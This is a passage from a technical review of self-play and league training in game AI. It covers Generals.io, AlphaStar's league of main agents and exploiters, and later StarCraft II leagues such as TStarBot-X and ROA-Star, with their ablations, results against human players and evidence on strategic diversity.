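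The researchers tested seven algorithms in each game, trying 50 settings for each algorithm, then retrained with the best five settings, for 7,000 training runs in total. Three general-purpose policy gradient methods were the least exploitable overall. NFSP and DeepNash's method sometimes matched or nearly matched them but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly apart from some successful runs in one version of Hex, and a neural version of CFR was not competitive in any game.

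The researchers expected this result and did the tuning themselves, so they published all the runs. They tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not any of their dozens of successors. They also stopped training after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. The results show that simple self-play, with enough randomness and small enough updates, can produce less exploitable agents than these methods when training is limited. They don't show which method would be best with much more training, and none of the methods tested was a full league.

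### Generals.io without a league

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general. They see only the squares near their own territory, and all players move simultaneously every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the two-player game in seven days on four graphics processors. It started from random play, always played against its current self, and received rewards based only on whether it won or lost. Early training games placed the two generals close together, because a random player would otherwise almost never find the enemy general.

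The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial from April to June 2026. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Counting some later games, it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and Schmid's earlier agent used human games, shaped rewards and a small population of training partners. They reported that self-play without shaped rewards produced an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy. The new agent beat the earlier one 22–1, and the single loss was due to a connection failure. In a separate test with smaller networks, shaped rewards gave a lead of about 150 Elo after one day of training, but only about 90 after two. More computation may therefore fix some of the problems that shaped rewards are used to solve.

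The agent's past did influence the final version in one way, because Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training instead of the newest network. Once early training was over, the averaged network was stronger than the newest one by a mean of 65 Elo across three large training runs. They suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the newest version no longer meets. Fictitious play also uses the past, but it averages strategies rather than network parameters, and Robinson's proof doesn't cover averaging parameters.

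The result shows that an agent trained without a league can beat the best people at a fairly complex game. A league might still have helped, since Straka and colleagues did not train one with the same amount of computation. Whether a league helps may also depend on the game. StarCraft II has many more kinds of unit and many more strategies that counter each other, so forgetting how to beat an old opponent could hurt an agent more there.

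Straka and colleagues measured neither exploitability nor style. The agent's strongest opponent had plenty of chances to find a weakness, because he played 256 games against the same frozen version. None of the 24 opponents who played at least ten rated games during the trial won more than half of them. But KataGo also had an excellent record before researchers trained an adversary to beat it. Training an adversary should be feasible for Generals.io, because Straka and colleagues released their training code and a simulator that runs up to about 43 million turns a second on one processor. They also released the replays of the agent's rated games, so someone could compare its moves with people's.

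### Where the guarantees stop

Like Robinson's proof, the proofs behind these methods assume exact calculations, which networks only approximate. For instance, a network trained to imitate an average may copy it badly in rare situations. The proofs also don't cover DeepNash's adjustments at the end of training, such as deleting unlikely moves.

The proofs also concern different policies. For fictitious play and CFR, they apply to the average policy over training, and for PSRO, to a mixture of policies. DeepNash's method is designed so that the newest policy itself converges.

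In games with more than two players, someone can play an exact equilibrium strategy and still lose on average. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and everyone breaks even on average. Now suppose two of them always choose heads. The third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point a round. Neither of the other two could have gained anything without the other, so they have not found a flaw in the third player's strategy in the way that KataGo's adversary did.

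Programs can still do well in such games. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker. Sokota and colleagues' techniques produced the strongest program for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Both programs were tested against particular opponents, and those results don't guarantee how they would do against others.

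## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's league

The Generals.io agent beat the best human players after training only against its current self. DeepMind found that neither this approach nor fictitious self-play worked well on its own in StarCraft II, so it created league training. AlphaStar's opponents included agents trained only to expose weaknesses. If unusual opponents produce unusual play, AlphaStar's play should show it.

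### The game

In the usual competitive form of StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is preparing.

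Scouting matters because strategies counter each other. DeepMind compares three Protoss units (the Void Ray, Stalker and Immortal) to rock, paper and scissors.

New strategies are also hard to discover by trial and error. At each step AlphaStar chooses among about $10^{26}$ actions, and a game takes thousands of steps. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds a few flying units before it knows how to use them, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building more. An agent that plays only itself can then ignore flying units permanently, because its opponent ignores them too.

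### Three kinds of agent

The league had 12 learning agents, four for each race. All started as copies of networks trained to imitate people. At intervals the league added a frozen copy of a learning agent as an opponent for the others. After 44 days there were almost 900 of these frozen copies.

Three of the learners were main agents, one per race. These were the agents that DeepMind wanted to use in the end, and their goal was to beat everyone. A main agent divided its training games as follows:

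- 35% were self-play, which here means games against the current main agents of all three races.
- 50% were against frozen players from the whole league, chosen by prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP).
- 15% were against older main agents that it could no longer beat and against past main exploiters. If there were none that still caused trouble, these games went to self-play.

The league froze a copy of each main agent every two billion steps, or about twice a day. Main agents never restarted.

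Another three learners were main exploiters, which trained only to beat the main agents. A new exploiter would lose almost every game against a strong main agent and learn little. It therefore played older versions of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level, half of the time and when its chance of winning was below 20%. Once it beat all three current main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps, the league froze a copy. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation network.

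The other six were league exploiters. They trained against every frozen player to find strategies that no player in the league could counter. The league froze a copy of a league exploiter when it beat all the players in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps. The exploiter itself then had a 25% chance of being reset. No main exploiter targeted the league exploiters, so training did less to correct their weaknesses.

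DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practice. These friends try to expose the player's flaws rather than beat everyone, so they may use strategies that would fail against most opponents. The resets encouraged exploiters to find different flaws. An exploiter that restarts from human play should be less likely to repeat its last attack than Tseng and colleagues' Go attackers, each of which started from the one before.

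### Choosing opponents by win rate

PFSP chooses an opponent according to how often the learner beats it. If $x_B$ is the learner's win rate against a frozen player $B$, the chance of drawing $B$ is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Ordinary fictitious self-play (FSP) gives every candidate the same weight. PFSP normally uses $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favors opponents that the learner finds difficult. Vinyals and colleagues leave the exponent $p$ open in their description. A larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

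Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead. This weight is highest at a win rate of 50%, so they mostly play opponents of about their own strength. For a learner with three possible opponents, the rules give these shares of games:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | FSP | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
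| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference is larger in a big league. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 frozen players but only 10% against one exploiter. Under FSP, it meets that exploiter in 1% of games and can have an excellent average record without learning to defend against it. With $(1-x)^2$ weighting, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the other 99 players' weights total 0.99, so the exploiter takes up 45% of the games. That share falls as the main agent learns to defend, and the exploiter's weight drops to zero if the main agent wins every game against it.

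Like prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) in AlphaStar's league, OpenAI Five's rule for choosing opponents favored difficult ones. But OpenAI Five's pool held only past versions of one agent, whereas PFSP could pick opponents that had trained for a different purpose.

### Four uses of human data

AlphaStar's opponents were all programs, but human games influenced every stage of its training. DeepMind first trained one network per race to predict the actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. It then fine-tuned them on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. These networks could build every unit in the game and varied their strategy between games, so the league started with a range of strategies.

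During reinforcement learning, a penalty based on KL divergence kept agents close to the imitation network. The penalty applied to each action separately, and small changes to many actions can add up to a large change in strategy. Suppose the imitation network has 20 chances to build an extra worker and takes each with a probability of 0.5. It will build at least 15 extra workers in about 2% of games. An agent that raises the probability to 0.6 will build that many in about 13% of games, although the divergence on each decision is only 0.02. This may be how AlphaStar developed an unusual style while most of its choices stayed close to human ones.

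A main agent could also earn extra reward for following a strategy from a human replay. It received a summary listing the first 20 units and buildings in order and, separately, everything that appeared during the game. For the build order, the reward depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. For the longer list, it depended on how many entries differed. Each reward applied with a probability of 25%, and in some games the agent had no human strategy to follow.

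These targets kept main agents practicing openings that they might otherwise have abandoned. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II league, AlphaStar's exploiters did not use the targets. When AlphaStar played people online, DeepMind gave it no target, so it chose its own strategy.

The last use of human data was to reset the exploiters. Main exploiters went back to the imitation network after each attempt, and league exploiters sometimes did, so an exploiter's strategy didn't have the full 44 days of training to grow strange. Each main exploiter started near human play and moved towards whatever beat the main agents at that moment.

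### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system on one map, with only Protoss against Protoss. They limited training to ten billion steps, roughly a twentieth of what each agent had in the full league. On their Elo scale, a bot that does nothing is rated 0, the game's own "very easy" bot 418 and its "elite" bot 603.

Without any human data, the agent scored only 149. The imitation network scored 936 with no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that started from this network but used no other human data raised the score by only 84 points, to 1,020. Adding the KL penalty raised it to 1,400, and then adding the human build orders raised it to 1,540.

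Staying near human play made AlphaStar's later training much more productive, the opposite of what happened in Go. But the test was short, so it doesn't rule out learning StarCraft II from scratch. In Generals.io, the advantage of shaped rewards shrank as training continued, and AlphaStar's advantage from human data could also shrink with longer training.

The researchers also changed the opponents while holding the rest fixed. They recorded each agent's Elo rating and, as a measure of forgetting, its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

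| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play scored only 21 Elo points below the mixture, so the agent trained on the mixture would win only slightly more than half of the games between them. But the self-play agent typically had some past version that it beat less than half the time, while the agent trained on the mixture still won 71% of games against its most difficult past version. FSP also protected against forgetting, but it learned slowly because it spent so many games on players it already beat almost every time.

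The forgetting was mild in this test. The lowest win rate was 46%, which is close to even and far from the complete reversals of rock-paper-scissors. Forgetting could be worse over 44 days and with three races, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

Exploiters made more difference. A league with only main agents produced an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Given the total gain of 284 points, the agent from the full league should win roughly 70% of games against the one trained without exploiters.

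These figures may make the full league look slightly better than it is. The test opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters. Agents trained with league exploiters were more familiar with that kind of opponent, which made up about a third of the test. A league with exploiters also trains more agents, so it may have used more computation in total.

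Vinyals and colleagues also measured how exploitable whole leagues were. Their measure, relative population performance, is the expected result when two leagues each choose their best mixture of players against the other. It rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. This is good evidence that exploiters made the league harder to beat. However, it covers only opponents that the researchers had already trained, and a newly trained adversary or a person could still find a strategy that none of them had tried.

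### Where the odd strategies were

The clearest evidence about what exploiters did comes from games between frozen players. Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles among these players, requiring a win rate of at least 70% at each step. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but this explains little of the difference. If a quarter of the frozen players were main agents, as a quarter of the learners were, groups of three with an exploiter would outnumber groups without one by about 63 to 1. Cycles with an exploiter outnumber cycles without one by 15,000 to 1.

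Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and also beat the exploiters. The exploiters tried many combinations of units, and their strategies countered one another, so none was best. Most of the league's specialist strategies therefore belonged to agents that DeepMind never entered on the public ladder.

Exploiters could still influence how main agents played. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, showed a game in which AlphaStar plugged a gap in a wall of buildings with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals, a project leader, attributed this habit to reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters, which would have slipped through any gap. This precaution can look unnecessary to someone who has never faced the attack it prevents.

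The main agents appear to have become more robust. They did increasingly well against the 17 human-style strategies, which included early flying units and the cannon rush, an attack with defensive towers built near the enemy's base. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium mixture of all the frozen players at each point in training. Most of the weight was on recent players, as one would expect if the league was not cycling through earlier strategies.

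"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" also treats the declining performance of main exploiters as a sign that the main agents became more robust. This is weaker evidence because performance was measured against the whole league, so an exploiter's rating would also fall if its attack became more specialised and worked against fewer players. Main exploiters used a great deal of hardware, but they trained for at most about 22 hours before a reset. They could therefore have missed attacks that take a long time to find, such as one of those used against KataGo.

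### Why a varied league can escape cycles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of why leagues help. It describes the strategies in a game as forming a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis. Strategies at the same height are similar in skill and beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where there are many ways to be fairly good, and narrows towards the strongest play.

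Suppose that three strategies at one level behave like rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth, stronger strategy beats all of them. Self-play can circle among the first three, but a learner that has to beat all three at once needs the fourth, because each of the three loses to one of the others. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that if the training opponents include a complete group of strategies like the first three, any policy that beats every one of them must belong to a stronger group.

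They tested the idea on small games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A simple learning rule started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. With a small population, the rule kept cycling through the same strategies. With a population above a certain size, it reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment.

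The theory also suggests why human data and a league can partly substitute for each other. A network that imitates good players starts above the widest part of the top, so the league has fewer cycles to cover. AlphaStar used both, which is consistent with StarCraft II having a particularly wide top but does not prove it.

In theory, the game contains enormous cycles of strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues imagine players who meet early and identify themselves through tiny movements, using 60 actions a second for ten minutes. Each player then consults a table that says whether to win or lose against that opponent. Because the table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, it can produce a cycle of $2^{36{,}000}$ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof establishes how many cycles are possible but not how many a learner will meet.

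The AlphaStar league is better evidence for that. Its table of results has the spinning-top shape, and *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) broadly supports the same conclusion using an 888-player version of the table. But both analyses describe players from one training process, so the shape may partly reflect how DeepMind built the league. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that early players look unusually weak because every later player trained to beat them, and that cycles appeared as the league added exploiters.

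### The first matches against professionals

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0, first Wünsch and then Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa. DeepMind announced the matches the following January. This version played only Protoss, on one map, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. It could see details of everything visible on the map without moving a camera.

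Its league was also different. It ran for 14 days, and DeepMind gave each agent its own goals. One agent might train to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat many competitors and build more of a particular unit. Some of the variety the professionals faced therefore came directly from reward design.

Early in training, agents in this league favored risky attacks such as cannon rushes, but dropped them as they learned to defend. Later agents built more workers than people normally do. DeepMind presented this as a strategy discovered in the league, while *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, listed it among decisions professionals would consider questionable. AlphaStar's ten wins don't show whether the extra workers were a useful reserve against raids or a waste that better fighting made up for.

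Wünsch said that AlphaStar turned well-known strategies on their heads, while Komincz was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". Each professional had faced five different agents, one per game. The Escapist notes that a player who spotted an agent's weakness never got a second game against that agent to exploit it.

### Speed and the camera

DeepMind initially argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Its agents averaged about 280 actions a minute, while Komincz averaged 390 and Wünsch 678. But many human actions do nothing useful, such as when professionals repeatedly press keys and switch between groups of units during quiet periods.

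Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked replays to see when each player acted fastest. Komincz's peaks in one game came early, when little was happening, whereas AlphaStar's came in battle. Professionals in other matches mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute during combat, measured over five seconds, and Korzekwa found no clear case of a person fighting at more than about 450. In each of its wins against Komincz, AlphaStar had at least one burst of nearly 500 or more, in which every action was precise and useful.

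Korzekwa judged for himself which actions belonged to combat, and says he is not an expert at the game. His conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match is still more convincing than DeepMind's comparison of averages. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

In a live game in January, Komincz beat an AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera. He found a mistake that the agent kept making. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* describes the agent chasing his flying transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. The agent could have built one Phoenix, a flying fighter, to destroy the transport, and a human professional would have corrected the mistake after the first time.

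The prototype had trained for only seven days, and Korzekwa thinks the short training and the camera were the main reasons it lost, though he can't rule out that the earlier agents had the same weakness. DeepMind had estimated the camera version's skill at over 7,000 MMR, StarCraft's rating scale, which would put it above both professionals. One loss is little evidence against that estimate, but the estimate came from an internal leaderboard, and strong results within a league don't guarantee strong results against people.

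The final version had to use a camera and was held to the tighter limit of 22 actions in five seconds. It also reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds, on top of the time it chose to wait between observations, which averaged 370 milliseconds. In its online Protoss games it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, slightly more than the human average of 165. Its peaks were lower, though. It exceeded 503 a minute only 0.1% of the time, while human players exceeded 739 that often. These figures cover whole games, so Korzekwa's question about battles remains partly open.

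DeepMind's limits on AlphaStar's actions changed how it played. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that its earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate". It often favored one type of unit and ended the game with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind imposed the limits.

DeepMind's finding that a looser limit hurt performance fits his account. Doubling the limit reduced Elo from 1,540 to 1,411, removing it reduced Elo to 1,392, and halving it reduced Elo by only four points. The researchers did not measure the variety of strategies in this test. If they are right that faster agents explored fewer strategies, part of what looked strange in January came from the interface and would have appeared regardless of which opponents AlphaStar trained against.

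### Results on the ladder

In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, against people who had opted in. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Its Protoss agent won 25 games and reached a rating of 6,275, its Terran agent won 18 and reached 6,048, and its Zerg agent won 18 and reached 5,835. All three were in Grandmaster, the game's highest league.

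AlphaStar played at a professional level, but not a superhuman one. Wünsch's rating was 6,336. Under the rating model DeepMind used, the Protoss agent would win about 46% of games against a player with that rating, and the Zerg agent would win about 19%.

DeepMind meant the test to be blind, and few players seem to have recognized AlphaStar during a game. But Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some became suspicious because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games. In replays, they saw actions that would be very difficult or impossible for a person. DeepMind stopped that round of testing and later spread the games over more accounts.

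One clue in the replays was that AlphaStar used no control groups, the shortcuts that let people select a set of units with one key. Korzekwa knew of no high-level player who did without them. The habit is strange but not a mistake, because AlphaStar's interface lets it select any set of units directly.

Other oddities were mistakes. Players who believed they had met AlphaStar shared games in which their opponent blocked itself into its base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous passage to reach one enemy, or stuck with a failing plan. Korzekwa collected these examples in September 2019, before DeepMind published its results, so some may come from versions that had trained less. Wünsch also saw the later AlphaStar make many errors, including killing its own units with an attack that damages everything in an area.

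### Did the league make it strange?

The professional player Diego Schwimer attributed AlphaStar's unusual style to the league. That is plausible because the exploiters exposed main agents to many attacks that a person might never try. But the ablations measured strength and forgetting, and none compared the style of agents trained with and without exploiters.

The paper also doesn't report how often AlphaStar's actions matched human ones. The evidence is mostly the opinions of three professional players who advised DeepMind. Wünsch found that the final version played a "real" game of StarCraft and was better than people in some ways and worse in others. Komincz said that it had developed its own strategies, but that he could still see weaknesses. DeepMind released the replays, so an analyst could test these impressions by comparing AlphaStar's build orders and armies with those of human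 players at the same rating, then checking which differences were already present in the imitation network's games.

The ladder provides even less evidence about exploitability because, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, it did not test AlphaStar under repeated play. Even without it, AlphaStar's opponents won about a third of the time. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

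A direct test would freeze the final agents and let professionals play them for weeks, as Niemeijer did with Ataraxos, or train a new exploiter against them with no time limit. Vinyals and colleagues report neither. The league had already run a limited version of the second test many times, but its exploiters restarted often and its main agents kept changing. The exploiters found no lasting weakness, which is encouraging, but they all started from the same human-trained networks and may have missed the same attacks.

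## StarCraft II: what later leagues showed about diversity

AlphaStar's league used more than 3,000 cores of Google's specialised chips, so it was unclear whether a smaller league of the same design would still produce many strategies. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built a smaller one and found that it produced few strategies.

### A small league that lost its variety

*TStarBot-X* describes a league that trained only Zerg agents, on one map, and processed training data at about a thirtieth of the speed of AlphaStar's league. The researchers first followed AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several runs the main agent settled within days on an early attack with either Zerglings (small, cheap fighters) or Roaches (sturdier ones). The whole league built few kinds of unit. Human players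 know both attacks well, so the agents' play had become narrow but not especially strange.

The researchers blame insufficient exploration, and the way exploiters restart probably made it worse. AlphaStar's exploiters could return to the imitation network and catch up with the main agent within one training period. In Tencent's smaller league, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. With fewer steps, the exploiters stayed too weak to exploit a main agent that had never restarted, and the gap grew as training went on. They also restarted from a weaker imitation network, which lost some games to players in Platinum, a middling division, while AlphaStar's ranked above 84% of players.

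The researchers therefore gave the exploiters a head start from human data. They trained one imitation network on 309,571 replays, then made six variants by training it further on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks (flying units), tunnels that carry an army across the map, or attacks with workers. Specialised exploiters started from these variants, and a penalty kept them close to their starting point. An exploiter could also continue from an earlier exploiter that still beat the main agent in 20–50% of games.

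In week-long tests, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades. The main agents that trained against them were clearly stronger than those in the copy of AlphaStar's league, although the league as a whole was only slightly stronger. A larger improvement came from penalizing each agent for differing too much from its own version of about 12 hours earlier, which had little to do with opponents.

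After 57 days of training, the main agent could adapt to its opponent. Against an exploiter that used Mutalisks, which fly, it built many Hydralisks, which can shoot flying units. It won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players, but two of the players were not using their usual race, and the agent didn't have to move a camera. Nobody played it more than 13 times, so these games provide little evidence about how exploitable it was.

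The researchers also counted the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built in its published games against people. Against other Zerg players it used only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. So a very large league doesn't guarantee that its main agent will vary its play. TStarBot-X's main agent also preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers when it played itself, despite its more varied league. A few units may work best in this match-up, and training against varied opponents may help only when an opponent tries a different strategy.

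### Giving exploiters a goal

A later Tencent league, ROA-Star, played Protoss. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues first rebuilt AlphaStar's league at their own scale and saw its exploiters gradually lose the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that searching the whole space of strategies was too hard against a strong opponent, so they gave most exploiters a specific human build order to follow.

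The exploiters' build orders came from a list of 193. When an exploiter restarted, it had a 50% chance of resetting to the imitation network and receiving a build order that the main agent executed badly. This pushed it towards strategies that the main agent had barely explored. It had a 30% chance of starting as a copy of the main agent and refining one of that agent's most successful build orders. Otherwise, like AlphaStar's exploiters, it had no set build order to follow.

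AlphaStar's reward for matching a build order worked poorly with unfamiliar ones. Agents earned much of the reward by making the common units on the list and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues rewarded each correct item only until the first mistake, and trained the network directly to choose the item it had missed. On six unusual build orders, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never built the last item, while those trained with the new method built it in 50–80% of the games in which everything before it was correct.

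ROA-Star's agents also modelled their opponents. Huang and colleagues trained a network on human replays to infer an opponent's hidden units, research and buildings from what a player could see. The agents received the network's summary of the opponent as an extra input and earned a reward when scouting made the network's predictions more accurate.

To test these changes, the researchers trained several versions of the league for five days each and played their main agents against one another.

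| League | Main agent's lowest win rate against another main agent |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| Exploiters given random human build orders | 12% |
| Exploiters given selected build orders | 21% |
| Opponent modelling, ordinary exploiters | 19% |
| Selected build orders and opponent modelling | 50% |

The second and third leagues changed only the exploiters, so they are good evidence that better-chosen opponents make a main agent more robust. But opponent modelling helped almost as much in a league with ordinary exploiters. Some of AlphaStar's weakness may therefore come from failing to notice what an opponent is doing, which extra practice partners don't necessarily fix. DeepMind's published replays support this. Huang and colleagues observe that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in those games and that Grandmaster players easily beat it with cannon rushes, although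 it had met that attack in training.

The new exploiters were also more varied. Huang and colleagues scored each league on how much its exploiters' units and technologies differed. The score is near zero if any two exploiters are almost identical. After ten days on the same hardware, ROA-Star scored 0.229 and the copy of AlphaStar's league scored 0.002. The size of that gap depends on a scale the researchers chose. Both leagues had four learning agents, so ROA-Star's higher score didn't come from having more agents.

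### Compute and professional opponents

Huang and colleagues say that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, but their figures for a single agent show a smaller difference. ROA-Star's main agent trained on about 44 billion steps over 50 days, compared with 190 billion over 44 days for one of AlphaStar's agents. It used 64 GPUs, compared with 256 TPU cores for AlphaStar's agent, and slightly more CPU cores. AlphaStar trained 12 agents and ROA-Star trained four, so AlphaStar used about thirteen times as many steps in total. But AlphaStar learned to play all three races on four maps, while ROA-Star learned only Protoss against Protoss on one map.

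ROA-Star's games against humans are better evidence than AlphaStar's, because the same people played it repeatedly. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games in two sessions a week apart. They could study replays between games, and two chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with each of the others. It also won three of five games against herO, who was ranked second.

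These results suggest that ROA-Star was about as good as a top professional, though Huang and colleagues call it superhuman. They also conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. Its win rate started high against all three players, then fell as they learned its habits. If it was ahead early and finished 10–10, it must have lost most of the later games, so at least two of the players may have been finding weaknesses. Twenty games were too few to show how far its win rate would have dropped.

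### A cheaper exploiter and its blind spot

Training exploiters for long enough to catch a strong main agent is expensive. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed this up by using the main agent's own judgement of the game. At each step before the end, the exploiter receives the reward

$$r - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s', a),$$

where $r$ is the game's ordinary reward and $Q(s', a)$ is the frozen main agent's estimate of how well it will do if it takes action $a$ in the new situation $s'$. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. An exploiter that puts its opponent in a position the opponent dislikes therefore gets credit immediately, without waiting for the game to end. In Connect Four and a version of Atari Boxing, these exploiters learned faster than ones rewarded only for winning. In Boxing, a simple reward for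 each punch worked better still.

The method depends on the main agent evaluating positions reasonably well, so it could fail in the cases that matter most. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of each game that it lost to the cyclic attack. An exploiter trained this way would have received a penalty throughout that attack. Bairamian and colleagues keep $\alpha$ small (0.01 in Connect Four and 0.005 in Boxing), so winning still matters more. Even so, the method is probably better at finding weaknesses that the main agent's evaluations partly reflect than ones they miss entirely.

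### Changing who plays whom

The Tencent leagues changed rewards, starting points and opponents together. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of opponents in *Pick Your Battles*. They trained populations of four Protoss agents with AlphaStar's network design and its method of learning from human replays, but without exploiters or frozen copies. The populations differed in which agents learned from games against which others.

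| Who each agent trained against | Best agent's win rate | Unit types built | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including itself | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Three agents in a cycle, a fourth against everyone | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| The next agent in a cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| Mostly agents it already beat (rectified Nash) | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Only its own past version | 44% | 53% | 0% |

The win rate is against test agents that followed fixed strategies. The next column is the share of the game's 19 Protoss unit types that the population built in at least 5% of games. The diversity score compares the two most similar agents in each population. A score of 39% means that, for at least one unit type, even those two differed by about 62 percentage points in how often they built it.

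When four agents trained separately by self-play, at least two of them built almost the same things, and the four together used only ten types of unit. When all four trained against each other, they used 17. This is the clearest evidence from StarCraft II that opponents affect the variety of play, because the game, network and training length stayed the same.

More diversity added little strength, though. The most diverse population's best agent won only three percentage points more often than the best self-play agent, and the figures have no error ranges. The simple cycle covered more units than self-play but won far less often. Every population also had at least one test opponent that none of its four agents ever beat.

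The results were also the opposite of what Garnelo and colleagues had seen in simpler games. In a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, agents that all played each other had the same goal and tended to move between strategies together, while arranging the matchups in a cycle kept their strategies different. Garnelo and colleagues warn against assuming that a training scheme that works in a simple game will work in StarCraft II.

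### What counts as a different opponent

The rectified Nash scheme comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who wanted a measure of diversity that ignores harmless differences. They first find an equilibrium mixture of the population, in which agent $i$ has probability $p_i$. If $\phi_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s average result against agent $j$, the population's effective diversity is

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j \max(\phi_{ij}, 0).$$

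For rock, paper and scissors, each $p_i$ is one third and there are three winning pairs, so the total is $3 \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{3}$. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the total. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium contains only that agent and effective diversity is zero, however strange the others are.

To increase this number, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent in the equilibrium against the ones it beats or ties with. Training rock against scissors makes it a better rock, whereas training it to beat paper makes it more like scissors, and doing the latter with all three erases their differences. But Garnelo and colleagues found in their simple games that agents that concentrate on opponents they already beat become better exploiters and can also be easier to exploit.

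The scheme did best in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide coins among several areas and whoever wins more areas wins. Its populations beat those from self-play and two other methods. In StarCraft II its populations had almost no diversity, because training collapsed onto a single agent. Czarnecki and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that Blotto lacks the spinning-top shape of games that people play for fun. Blotto players need to mix more and more strategies as their skill increases, whereas in a spinning-top game the number of useful alternatives shrinks towards the highest skill levels.

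### How many opponents a league needs

Czarnecki and colleagues prove a result about population size for an idealised game in which strategies fall into layers of skill and each strategy beats everything in the layers below. Suppose the population has reached a layer of seven strategies that beat each other in cycles. Each newcomer must beat every current member, so it can't be a copy of one. If the population has room for all seven, it eventually contains the whole layer, and then only a strategy from a higher layer can beat them all. If it has room for only three, a discarded strategy can return and the cycle can continue.

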